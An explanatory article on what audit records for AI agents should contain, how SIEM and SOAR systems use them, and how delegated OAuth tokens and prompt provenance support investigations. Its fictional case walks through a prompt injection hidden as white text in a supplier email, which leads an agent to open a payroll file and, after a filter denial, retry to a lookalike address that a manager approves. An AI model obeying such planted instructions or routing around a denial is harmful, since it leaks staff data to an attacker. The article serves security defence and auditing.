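# Logging AI Activity for Security Operations: What an Audit Record Must Contain and How SIEM and SOAR Systems Use It

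## What an AI audit record is and how security teams use it

An audit record is a structured entry that an organisation keeps as evidence of who did what, when, to what, under which permission and with what result. The idea is much older than AI. One definition of *audit log* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is "a record providing documentary evidence of specific events". NIST's definition of *audit trail* is stricter, requiring the record to be sufficient to reconstruct the activities that led to an operation, from inception to result.

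AI assistants make that test harder to pass. A programmer fixes the steps of ordinary business software in advance, and an investigator can read them in the code. In an AI agent, a language model chooses the steps while the agent runs, and its choice may result from a sentence in a document written by a stranger.

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text it receives, which is called the prompt. In a company's assistant, the prompt usually begins with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, followed by the user's request. The application often adds a retrieved source, which is a document, message or database entry that it fetches. Nothing in the combined text reliably separates instructions from reference material, so an attacker can hide instructions in a document that the model may follow, an attack known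 as prompt injection.

An agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. A tool call is the model's request to run a function, such as searching the web, querying a database or sending an email. Ordinary software runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes agents as systems that pursue loosely specified goals without continuous human intervention. Its example of prompt injection is a phishing email whose text causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

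### The supplier's email

The following example and all its details are fictional. Corrin Tools, a manufacturer, gives its office staff an assistant that can search mail, open files and send messages. The agent behind it works through a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person, named svc-assist. A filter checks every tool call and allows it, denies it or holds it for approval. The recorded result is called a policy decision. The events below take place on Tuesday 15 September 2026.

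1. At 16:31:04 Marta Lind, an accounts clerk, asks the assistant to summarise the latest email from Delmar Packaging, a supplier.
2. At 16:31:07 the agent calls the mail tool and retrieves the email. Below the visible message, in white letters on a white background, an attacker has placed instructions to find the newest payroll file and send it to a given address, or to a second address if the first fails.
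3. At 16:31:12 the agent opens payroll-september.xlsx. The filter allows this, because svc-assist has access to the whole finance folder. Lind herself has no access to payroll.
4. At 16:31:18 the agent calls the email-sending tool with the file attached and a free webmail account as the recipient. Corrin has a rule against sending attachments to webmail accounts, and the filter denies the call.
5. At 16:31:25 the agent calls the same tool with the second address, on a domain one letter different from Delmar's. No rule forbids this. A rule about attachments to new outside recipients does apply, and the filter holds the call for approval.
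6. At 16:33:40 Owen Pryce, a finance manager on his way into a meeting, approves the call on his phone. His screen displays the recipient and the file name, but not the denial two minutes earlier.
7. At 16:33:42 the tool sends the email, and a few seconds later Lind receives an accurate summary of Delmar's message, with no mention of payroll.

Every component did what its configuration permitted. The agencies' guidance calls the weakness at step 3 a "confused deputy", meaning that someone without the necessary rights gets a trusted program to use its rights for them. In the agencies' scenario, also hypothetical, an attacker exploits an over-privileged procurement agent to change contracts and approve payments. Because the actions run under a trusted agent identity, the audit logs look legitimate and the organisation is slow to notice.

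### From the event to the response

The filter writes a record of the denial at 16:31:18, and a collector (a small program, also called a forwarder) picks up the record and passes it on. Security telemetry consists of records that systems continuously send to a security team in this way so that it can detect attacks and misuse.

AI audit records go mainly to a SIEM (security information and event management) platform, which collects records from many systems, searches them and raises alerts. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) recommends that systems first send their logs to a separate repository, from which the SIEM draws the recent ones. Processing in a SIEM can damage a log, and the system that produced it may keep its own copy only for a short time, so investigators need an original stored elsewhere. The original is especially important in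 a case like Corrin's, where the exact wording of a prompt or an email may turn out to be the evidence.

Once the record arrives, the SIEM has to make it comparable with records from other products, which it can do by translating them all into a common schema. One product may name a field "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress", and their clocks may be set to different time zones. The SIEM then applies rules to the combined records. A rule that raises an alert at every denial is too broad, because an agent may trigger the filter many times a day for harmless reasons. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that security teams who face too many false positives develop "alert fatigue" and miss real incidents or respond to them late. A rule that is too narrow produces no alert during a real incident, and the team may assume that nothing is wrong.

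Suppose Corrin's rule looks for a denied outgoing attachment followed within ten minutes by a successful one from the same user request. The SIEM runs the rule at 17:00 and finds a match. Corrin has no night shift, so Priya Nair, a security analyst, opens the alert at 08:40 on Wednesday. She has to decide whether it was caused by an attack or by a clerk mistyping an address, so she checks the audit records that triggered it.

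If she judges the alert genuine, she can start a playbook in the company's SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) system. A playbook is a prepared sequence of response steps for one kind of alert, which the SOAR software carries out. Corrin's playbook might block the lookalike domain and revoke svc-assist's credentials. Organisations can also let a playbook start without an analyst, which would have mattered at 17:00. However, a badly configured system may cause disruption by treating normal behaviour as an incident and isolating it. Revoking svc-assist's credentials would stop the assistant for everybody at Corrin, and it would not bring the payroll file back. According to the same guidance, SOAR does not replace human responders, and an organisation should usually get its SIEM working well before it buys a SOAR system.

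### Four records of one tool call

The denied call at 16:31:18 could leave traces in several places, and people tend to call all of them logs. They serve different readers.

| Kind of record | What it would hold for the call at 16:31:18 | Questions it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging log | Time, name of the software module, "send failed: policy error" | Did the code work? If not, where did it stop? |
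| Observability trace | The call as one step among the others in Lind's request, with its start, its duration and the step that triggered it | What came before and after? Which step was slow or failed? |
| Audit record | Lind as requester; agent and version; svc-assist; the tool, recipient and file; the rule that applied; the answer "deny" | Who asked, what acted for them, on what, and under which rule? |
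| Security alert | Name of the detection rule, severity, and links to the denied call and the later successful one | What should an analyst look at now, and how urgently? |

The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for instrumenting software, defines a log as a timestamped message from a service or other component. Logs alone usually lack context, such as where in the program a call came from. A trace supplies that context by linking all the steps of one request, each of which is called a span. In Corrin's case, the trace would run from Lind's question to the summary she received, with separate spans for searching the mail, opening the payroll file and each of the two attempts to send.

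A trace therefore comes close to what Nair needs, and a company could build its audit records from the same instrumentation. But engineers use traces to find faults and slow components, so they often need only a sample of requests and may delete the data after a few weeks. An auditor needs every request, because the one in dispute may be missing from a sample. Traces may also lack information that an audit requires. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that records prompts and tool names but leaves out approvals, categories of data, the identity of callers or any protection against alteration. Such a dashboard would be good enough for an operator but would fail an audit.

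Unlike the other three, an alert is an inference from records and can be wrong. Nair's alert, for example, would look much the same if Lind had mistyped Delmar's address and the agent had corrected it.

### What a conventional API log leaves out

Most companies already log the traffic between their programs. An API is the interface through which one program calls another, and an endpoint is the address of one function in it. Corrin's mail server log would show that svc-assist successfully called the endpoint for sending mail at 16:33:42. That entry would be accurate, but it would read the same if the assistant had sent a delivery note to a customer.

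Cloud providers' logs contain more detail, but they centre on the same fact. *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, gives a sample entry for a call to a language model in May 2026, with the account that made the call, the time, the network address, the client software and the name of the model. These fields identify which credentials called which model. In a sample entry for an AWS gateway that connects agents to their tools, the identity is an "assumed role", a set of permissions that software takes on for a session. If an application serves a thousand employees through one such role, the log shows the same identity for all of them.

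So the log doesn't record whose request started the agent, what instructions were in the model's input at that moment, or which document supplied them. Nair could read every line that svc-assist produced on Tuesday without learning that Delmar's email was a cause.

Some of the relevant detail may not exist unless someone turned on logging before the incident. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* explains that CloudTrail does not log "data events" by default. These are operations on or in a resource, such as reading a stored object, and are often high-volume. Logging of model invocations is a separate feature, which an administrator has to enable after setting up a place to store the logs.

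Some commercial products already produce records designed for AI. The audit log for Microsoft's Copilot assistants can include the user, the agent and its version, the model and its version, and the files, emails or other resources that the assistant accessed. For each resource, it can give a sensitivity label, the policy that blocked or restricted access, and a flag if Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection there. Such a record would list Lind's name, Delmar's email and the payroll file together for Nair. It lists prompts and responses by identifier, so she would have to find their wording elsewhere, such as in a separate Microsoft tool that displays them to staff with the right permissions. She also could not treat a missing flag as evidence that the email was harmless, because the detector may have missed the white text.

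### The questions of the next morning

At 08:40 Nair knows that a payroll file probably went to an outside address. She needs answers to these questions:

- Who made the request during which the file left, and what exactly did she ask for?
- Which agent, in which version and with which model, opened the file?
- What text did the model have in its input at that point, and which part came from outside the company?
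- Why could the agent open a file that Lind could not?
- What did it try to send, to which addresses, and which rule decided each attempt?
- Who approved the second attempt, and what did the approval screen display?
- Did the email leave the company, and did Delmar's message reach anyone else's assistant?
- Is anything missing from the record, and could someone have altered it overnight?

The answer to the third question distinguishes an attack from employee misconduct. Without the text of the email, Lind is the obvious suspect because her request came first and the file left two and a half minutes later.

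Nian and colleagues reduce such lists to three questions: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Their example is close to Corrin's. An agent reads customer records and sends an email, but the audit record omits that a policy check blocked the first attempt, that the agent retried with different content, and that a human then approved. An auditor who sees only the final message cannot tell whether it passed the policy check the first time or got round the policy on a retry. At Corrin, the same omission would leave a record showing only a message to an apparent supplier and a manager's approval.

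The paper claims that the three questions cannot be answered with confidence for most deployed agent systems. That may well be right, but the paper's measurements do not establish it. They cover six open-source projects and use counts of security weaknesses as a proxy for poor records. They include no commercial deployments, where records like Microsoft's would be evidence against the claim.

Its vocabulary is still useful. Accountability is the goal, and it means that someone can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is a property of the system, which has to produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. The paper divides auditability into five conditions, including the integrity of the record. Auditing means reconstructing events from the evidence, checking them against policy and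 assigning responsibility. Nair can begin auditing on Wednesday, but it will be too late to add auditability, and without it Corrin has no sound way to divide the responsibility between Pryce, who approved the message, and whoever gave svc-assist access to the whole finance folder.

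## Recording who acted: user, agent and delegation

Corrin's mail server log contains only one name, svc-assist, and it identifies only a credential. Priya Nair needs five more identifiers to determine who acted. None of the six can replace another, because Marta Lind may use two agents in one afternoon, one agent may run as forty copies, and several agents may share an account.

| Identifier | Example for the payroll file | What Nair loses without it |
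|---|---|---|
| Human requester | marta.lind | The request that started the work, and any way to check whether that person had a right to the file |
| Agent as a registered product | office-assistant | Which of Corrin's agents acted, and so where to look for its configuration |
| Running instance | Copy 14, started at 08:02 | The means to isolate one faulty or hijacked copy; she has to suspect all forty |
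| Session | s-20931 | The boundary between Lind's request and others that the same copy handled in the same minute |
| Credential | svc-assist, key 7 | What to revoke, and whether a thief could have used the key from elsewhere |
| Owner | Head of office systems | Someone who can explain the access to the finance folder and decide to switch the agent off |

The record should also include the agent's version and model, which change more often than its name. The owner's name need not appear in every entry if a register of agents holds it, but the register must then keep past owners as well as the current one. Otherwise, if the assistant changed owners on Wednesday morning, a lookup at 08:40 could give Nair the name of someone who had no part in Tuesday's configuration.

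*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum set of fields for audit events. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Each event would record the authenticated agent identifier, the user or system that delegated the task (if there is one), the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time, and an identifier that links the event to others from the same request. It would also record any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any later revocation with its cause. The list omits the owner and uses one agent identifier for both the product and the running copy, so Corrin would have to add its own fields.

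### From a name to a verified identity

A name in a log is only as reliable as the check used to verify it. Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, the industry term for running software that needs access to other systems. Each agent receives exactly one identifier, written like a web address (such as spiffe://corrin.example/office-assistant), and a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. When the agent calls a service, it proves that it holds the key, and the service can then log the identifier as verified. The credentials expire quickly, and the issuing system can check the software and its environment before each renewal.

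A static API key, a fixed password for programs, has none of these properties. Anyone with a copy can use it, it contains no identity, and companies tend to leave it unchanged for a long time. The draft calls such keys an "antipattern" for agents and forbids giving the language model any access to credentials. If the key for svc-assist had been in the model's input on Tuesday, the attacker could have used the white text in Delmar's email to request the key instead of a payroll file, and the attacker's later calls would have looked like the assistant's own.

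### How a delegated token works

Verifying the agent does not identify Lind. Systems usually carry both identities using OAuth 2.0, a framework that gives software limited access to a service without the user's password. An authorization server checks a request and issues an access token, which the software presents to the service. Many tokens consist of named statements, called claims. The "sub" claim identifies the subject, the person or system on whose behalf the software requests access.

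*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how software can trade one token for another. The IETF published it as RFC 8693 in 2020, well before companies had agents of this kind. The standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the software receives a token that identifies only the user, so the receiving service cannot tell the software from the user. Under delegation, the software keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both.

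Suppose Corrin had rebuilt its assistant so that office-assistant passes file work to a sub-agent called file-agent, and both use delegated tokens.

1. Lind signs in, and office-assistant obtains a token with her as the subject.
2. office-assistant sends this token to the authorization server as the "subject_token" and its own credential as the "actor_token". It asks for a token that it can use to call file-agent.
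3. The server validates both and checks whether office-assistant may act for Lind. A "may_act" claim in her token can answer that question. The server then issues a token with Lind as the subject and office-assistant in an "act" claim, which identifies the current actor.
4. office-assistant calls file-agent with the new token. file-agent makes an exchange of the same kind and asks for a token for the file store.
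5. The server issues the token below. It places file-agent in the outer "act" claim and moves office-assistant one level inward.

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.corrin.example",
  "aud": "https://files.corrin.example",
  "sub": "marta.lind@corrin.example",
  "scope": "files.read",
  "exp": 1789490170,
  "jti": "tok-5518",
  "act": {
    "sub": "file-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "office-assistant"
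    }
  }
}
```

The "iss" claim identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" identifies the service that should accept it. "scope" limits what the token permits, "exp" is its expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, and "jti" is its identifier. Kasselman and colleagues advise services to log this identifier or a hash of the token (a short fingerprint computed from it) instead of the token itself, because a thief could reuse a logged token.

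When the file store receives this token, it may base its decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor, file-agent. The inner entry, office-assistant, records a prior actor. Jones and colleagues call prior actors "informational only" and exclude them from access decisions. Corrin therefore could not use the inner entry to enforce a rule such as "no finance files for requests that came through office-assistant", but Nair could still use it to trace the request back.

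Such a token would probably have changed the outcome on Tuesday. Lind has no access to payroll, so a store that checked her rights would have refused the file at 16:31:12 and logged all three names. However, the standard does not require that check. If an administrator had configured the store to trust file-agent with the whole finance folder, it would have released the file even with a valid token.

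A token also does not record why an agent acted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) separates two graphs that people often merge. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, while the provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow. Delmar's email caused the whole incident, but it does not appear in the delegation graph because a supplier has no authority over Corrin's files. If the attacker had asked for a price list that Lind is allowed to read, every token would have been valid and the delegation chain correct.

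### How far to trust the chain

The authorization server normally signs the token, so a recipient can detect changes to the nested entries, but the signature proves only that the server wrote them. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chain for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Addepalli, 2026) argues that the nested list gives no cryptographic proof of the path a request took, and proposes replacing it with an ordered, tamper-evident list of all actors. A later version, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), adds that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating a path over several exchanges. It defines six profiles, which variously disclose the full chain, part of it or only the current actor.

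One server may keep every prior actor while another keeps none, and the standard does not specify whether an agent that exchanges its token twice should appear twice. The value "file-agent" does not show whether the actor is a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors in different kinds of token, including a classification of actor types.

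An exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If Corrin cancels Lind's token at 17:00, the token that file-agent holds may remain valid until it expires. The authorization server should therefore log both tokens' identifiers at each exchange so that Nair can match the tokens later.

### Where one chain is not enough

Shared service accounts like Corrin's are common. Keycard, a company that sells an alternative, claims in Help Net Security's *Keycard helps developers secure autonomous AI agents with scoped access* (2026) that most teams connect agents through shared API keys, inherited credentials or persistent access. The remedy is to give each agent its own credential, but an old finance system may accept only svc-assist. The agent can then present its own credential to an intermediary that holds the svc-assist credential, and the intermediary can log Lind,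 office-assistant and the request identifier next to each use of the account. Matching requests to account use by time alone would fail whenever two requests used svc-assist in the same second.

A scheduled agent may have no requester. Suppose one of Corrin's agents checks supplier prices every night. It can obtain a token on its own authority. The record should leave the user field empty and give the schedule and the owner. It should not enter the administrator who set up the schedule two years ago as the user, because that person did not request the run.

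If Lind instead asks the assistant on Tuesday to send her a digest of supplier emails every morning, the agent acts for her while she is absent. OAuth allows this through a refresh token, which lets software obtain new access after the user's session has ended. The record should include Lind as the subject, the date she granted access, and the fact that she was not present. Otherwise, a run during her holiday looks as though she had been at her desk.

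When agents start sub-agents, the delegation chain gets longer and its members exist for less time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that operators cannot always see when this happens. They recommend letting an agent delegate without approval only if the grant has an expiry time and is part of a recorded chain of grants. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which agent A gives a task to agent B, B uses a third-party skill (an add-on that extends what an agent can do), and the log contains only B's call, so the link back to A is lost. They propose measuring the share of actions for which an auditor can recover the full chain, and the average length of the chains recovered. The share is more useful to Nair, because a chain of three names may be complete in one case and missing its first two members in another.

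A file-agent that exists for twenty seconds also needs an identifier that the platform never reuses. Otherwise, Tuesday's log entries could point to an agent that first ran on Thursday. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an Anthropic employee's draft for platforms that host many agent instances for each customer, specifies an opaque agent identifier that the platform may not reassign.

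When two companies' agents work together, neither company has a record of the whole delegation chain. Suppose Corrin's purchasing agent asks Delmar's sales agent to change a delivery. In the procedure Kasselman and colleagues recommend, the purchasing agent exchanges its token for a signed grant and presents the grant to Delmar's authorization server, which issues a token for Delmar's own service. They also require that these exchanges disclose only what the other side needs to make its decision, so Delmar may see a pseudonym instead of Lind's name. Investigators would later need a request identifier that appears in both logs, and Corrin would have to keep the key to the pseudonym. Each entry should also identify the issuer as well as the agent, because both companies may have an agent called office-assistant.

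Delmar would still have to decide whether this agent may change this delivery. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that World Bank specialist Marie Eichholtzer assessed that problem for government services in November 2026. She rated existing infrastructure strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partial at establishing on whose behalf an agent acts, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. The means to confirm that a specific action falls within the agent's authority was still "to be built". In her view, the record of each grant of authority should identify the person or company represented, who granted the authority, and who acts on it. It should also state what the actor may do and within what limits, whether they may act alone, whether they may pass the authority on, how long the grant lasts,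 and whether it is still in force.

A delegation chain does not show who influenced an action through shared memory. Suppose Owen Pryce tells the assistant on Monday that Delmar has a new address for invoices, and the assistant stores it in a memory shared by the whole finance team. On Tuesday Lind asks the assistant to send Delmar an invoice, and it uses Pryce's address. The token correctly identifies Lind as the subject, because Pryce delegated nothing in her session. But if the address was wrong, anyone relying on the record would blame Lind for Pryce's error. To prevent this, every memory entry should have its own identifier and be stored with the user, agent and session that wrote it, so that the record of each later action can refer to the entries it used. Nian and colleagues argue more generally that when an outcome results from joint behaviour, the auditor has to recover part of a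 network rather than a single chain.

### Registries and products

An agent registry is a list of the agents that an organisation recognises, with the role and permissions of each. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend periodically comparing the registry with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key that is not in it. An agent that appears in the log but not in the registry is then a reason for an alert. But a periodic comparison will miss most short-lived sub-agents, so the platform has to register each one when it starts.

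Several companies sell registries of this kind. According to Help Net Security's *Descope introduces dedicated identity infrastructure for AI agents and MCP ecosystems* (2026), Descope's product gives each agent an identity that includes the associated user, customer organisation, tool-level permissions and OAuth client identifier, and sends audit events to a SIEM. Keycard gives an agent its identity at start-up, ties every action to the originating user and request, and uses RFC 8693 to narrow permissions at each step. IBM advertises a unique identity for every agent and signed audit trails in *Agentic AI Identity Management*. These are vendors' descriptions of their own products, so a buyer can use them to learn which fields exist but would need to test whether the delegation chain stays intact after a failed token exchange or when an agent is compromised.

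Public bodies are moving in the same direction. In October 2026, NIST published ten design tenets for agent identity. Every agent should be an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it, according to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. The IETF's workload identity working group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version, which is official work in progress but not a standard. China has announced a unified identity framework for agents, and Estonia intends to assign them digital identities, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*.

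Specialists disagree about how much of this needs new standards. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, NIST received around 650 responses to its request for comments, and its identity lead, Ryan Galluzzo, described a divided community in which the larger camp prefers to extend existing standards. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, which presents the thinking behind the Kasselman draft, supports that camp, arguing that the field has an "assembly gap" rather than a standards gap. This argument is convincing for single agents inside one company, where OAuth and workload identities already supply the main fields, but less so for long delegation chains, given how many drafts now try to repair the "act" claim.

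### The agent's own identity or the user's

A more basic dispute is whether an agent should appear under its own name at all. It could simply sign in as the user.

An agent can sign in as the user today, even on websites that have no support for agents. This also limits the agent to what the user may do, which svc-assist failed to do at Corrin. A password manager can address the usual objection, that people must hand their passwords to a model. 1Password has a product for Anthropic's Claude that asks the user for biometric approval and fills in the credential itself, so the model never sees it. Access ends with the task, according to Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay*.

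When an agent enters a customer's password and one-time code, the site records an ordinary human login, and nothing in the session identifies the agent (Help Net Security, *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps*, 2026). If an order goes wrong, the site's log attributes it to the customer. The site also cannot apply different rules to agents, such as letting them place orders but not change payment methods. For public services, Eichholtzer likewise wants agents to have their own time-limited credentials and never use a citizen's login.

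An agent with its own identity can still leave a poor record, as svc-assist did, if the user's identity isn't passed along with the agent's. Corrin's options compare as follows for the attempt to open the payroll file.

| Arrangement | Names in the file store's log | Result for payroll-september.xlsx | How to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent signs in as the user | Lind | Refused, because Lind has no access | Suspend Lind's login, which also locks her out |
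| Agent uses only its own account | svc-assist | Allowed | Revoke svc-assist, which stops the assistant for everybody |
| Agent uses a delegated token | Lind, file-agent and office-assistant | Refused, if the store checks Lind's rights | Revoke the agent's credential or end the one session; Lind keeps working |

Delegation keeps the main advantage of signing in as the user, because the service can still limit the agent to Lind's rights. This makes a strong case for using it in a company's internal systems, where the drawback is mostly the work of issuing credentials and changing services to accept them.

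Outside the company, each website decides whether to accept delegation. Meta and the software company Sierra published a first draft of a Personal Agent Protocol in October 2026, which lets a site verify an agent and give it its own session. The draft is so recent that few sites can have adopted it, and some companies block agents. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent in September, and JPMorgan Chase blocked outside agents from directly accessing customer accounts in October. Until more sites accept delegation, Corrin's staff will sometimes let the assistant use their own logins. Corrin's agent platform should then record which agent used whose login, on which site and in which session. If a supplier later disputes an order, that record may be the only evidence that the assistant, not Lind, placed it.

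## Recording what the model was given: versions, prompts and retrieved sources

At about 16:31:10, the model behind Corrin's assistant received the text of Delmar's email and responded with a request to open payroll-september.xlsx. Even a complete delegation chain doesn't explain why the model made that request. To explain it, Priya Nair needs to know the model's input at that moment and exactly which model processed it.

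A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the application has to assemble the whole input again each time. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses "harness" for all the code that runs between model calls, including the code that assembles the input, runs the tools and shortens long conversations. The paper says the harness should write the audit record, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

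### What to store for each part of the input

For each part of the input, a record can hold the full text, a version number, a hash or a pointer to a copy elsewhere. Full text takes up space and often contains personal data. A version number is unreliable if an administrator can edit the text without changing the number. With a hash, Nair can check whether a stored text is the one the model received, but she cannot recover a lost text. A pointer becomes useless when somebody edits or deletes its target. Corrin therefore needs a different combination of these for each part of the input.

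| Part of the input | What to store for each model call | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact dated name that the provider returned | Corrin has no copy of the model to hash |
| System prompt | Version and hash, with the text kept once in a separate store | The same text serves thousands of calls |
| Tool definitions (the name, purpose and parameters of each tool, as described to the model) | Version and hash, with the text kept once | A reworded description can change which tool the model chooses |
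| Sampling settings | The values themselves | They are a few numbers |
| Filters on input and output | Version, result, and the text before and after any change | A filter may have removed the sentence that matters |
| Memory | Pointer to each entry used, and a hash of its text | Users and agents can overwrite entries |
| Conversation history | Pointers to earlier turns, and the text of any summary that replaced them | A summary exists nowhere else |
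| Retrieved passages | Pointer to the document and its version, a hash, and a copy of the passage if the document can change | The sender or owner may delete the original |

System prompts need extra care because many are templates. The harness may fill in the date, the user's name and the user's department before each call, so the hash of the finished text differs for every employee. Corrin should record the template's version, the inserted values and the hash of the text as sent. If it records only the template, Nair cannot see a malicious instruction contained in an inserted value.

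Standard instrumentation often leaves this material out. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes the system instructions, chat history and tool definitions optional, so they are recorded only if a company enables them. The document advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. Recording a hash avoids this problem because a hash has the same short length for any text.

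### A model's name is not its version

A provider usually releases several snapshots of a model under one public name, and each snapshot behaves differently. The public name is often an alias that the provider can point to a newer snapshot at any time. If the provider did this on Monday night, Corrin's assistant could behave differently on Tuesday even though nobody at Corrin had changed anything.

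OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model requested (for example, "gpt-4") and the model that responded ("gpt-4-0613"). GitLab's *AI Event Instrumentation Guide*, written for a software development platform, separates the provider ("anthropic"), the model family ("claude-3-5") and the dated name ("claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022"). It records the version of the agent or workflow in another field, because developers can change an agent's instructions without changing the model.

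The two names can also differ because of fallback routing. Many companies send their requests through a gateway, which passes a request to a second model if the first is overloaded or returns an error. The second model may be worse at resisting hidden instructions. For each attempt, the gateway should record the model it tried, the outcome and the reason for moving on. Otherwise, if the second model opened the payroll file, Nair might not know that Corrin had tested a different one.

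OpenTelemetry warns that instrumentation may record the wrong provider, because several services accept requests in OpenAI's format but host other companies' models or forward requests to them. The server's address and the model name in the response can help identify the actual provider.

All these fields depend on what the provider reports. A provider could change its safety filters or the software that runs the model without changing the dated name, and Corrin could not detect this directly. Corrin can run a fixed set of test prompts every day and keep the answers. A sudden shift in the answers would show that something had changed, but not what.

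### Why the same input can produce a different answer

Nair may want to replay Tuesday's input to find out whether the email caused the payroll request. The results will probably vary, even if the record is perfect.

A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and normally picks one at random. The "temperature" setting controls how far it strays from the most probable piece. Some providers also accept a seed, a number meant to fix the random choices, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most probable piece, but the output can still vary because servers process many customers' requests together, and the grouping can change how the arithmetic rounds. When two pieces are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks,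 and all the text after it depends on that choice.

A log of the request may not capture everything that determined the answer, because the server may also use information that the request does not contain. To avoid reprocessing a long conversation at every step, the server can keep its intermediate calculations in a store called the KV cache. Shah and Kathrotia report an experiment by Zhang and Yang on seven families of openly available models, in which an agent abandoned a line of work and the harness deleted it from the conversation. In 25 of 63 audited cases, the leftover cache changed a protected decision even though the request no longer contained the deleted text. Rebuilding the cache solved the problem every time. Shah and Kathrotia expect this failure mainly where a server keeps one session's state over many turns, so it may not affect every provider.

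The record must include the original output because Corrin may never be able to generate it again. Nair should also replay the input many times, since one harmless run would prove very little, and use simulated tools so that the agent cannot send the payroll file again. If the agent opens the file in eleven of twenty runs, the email is a plausible cause.

### The change to Grok's system prompt

In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, made on 14 May at about 3:15 AM PST, that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change circumvented the company's code review for prompts. xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, add checks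 so that employees could not alter a prompt without review, and set up a monitoring team working around the clock.

The statement did not name the person, quote the altered text or explain how the change got past the review. The time it gave is also ambiguous. California was on daylight saving time in May, so "3:15 AM PST" means 10:15 UTC if the writer meant local time, or 11:15 UTC if the writer meant standard time. Grok's reply to a user attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's account of its own configuration is generated text and cannot serve as evidence.

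To date and attribute such a change, a company would need these fields:

- **Hash of the system prompt as sent**, in the record of every model call. The first answer with an unfamiliar hash dates the change, and the last one dates the repair.
- **Old and new text**, in the change log, so that investigators can see which words somebody added.
- **Authenticated account and credential** of the person or program that made the change.
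- **Review identifier and reviewer**, with an explicit "none" if no review took place.
- **Deployment time in UTC and the servers affected**, because an edit may reach users hours after somebody saves it.

Someone who can bypass the review may also be able to bypass the change log. The hash is useful in that case because the harness computes it separately, from the text the model receives. A monitoring rule could compare it with a list of approved hashes and raise an alert at the first mismatch, without anyone having to notice strange answers. The hash would not show who made the change, and the account in the change log identifies a person only if nobody else could use it.

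xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In July Grok produced antisemitic posts. xAI traced them to an update of an "upstream code path" at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. The update was live for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model, NDTV adds, so a log of model versions would have shown nothing unusual.

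By then xAI was publishing its prompts, but the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that one of the instructions xAI blamed did not appear in the published history. He also criticised the manual publishing process in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. xAI's GitHub page lists the prompts as files in Jinja, a template language, so other code may fill in parts of the text later. Only a record made when the harness sends the prompt can establish what Grok received, because a public repository is good evidence only of what a company published.

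### Where each passage came from

The record needs six fields for each retrieved passage, such as the hidden text in Delmar's email.

| Field | Definition | Value for the hidden text in Delmar's email |
|---|---|---|
| Document identifier | A permanent name for the source, which survives renaming and moving | msg-7742 |
| Version | The state of the document when the tool read it, by number or hash | Hash of the email as received |
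| Passage | The part that entered the input | Characters 612 to 1,040 |
| Sensitivity label | How far the organisation may spread the content | Internal |
| Access decision | Whether the reader had permission, whose rights the system checked, and under which rule | Allowed, for svc-assist |
| Trust level | How far the agent may rely on the content or follow it | External, unverified |

People easily confuse sensitivity labels, which restrict where information may go, with trust levels, which restrict what may steer the agent. The payroll file is highly sensitive and fully trusted, while Delmar's email has low sensitivity and is untrusted.

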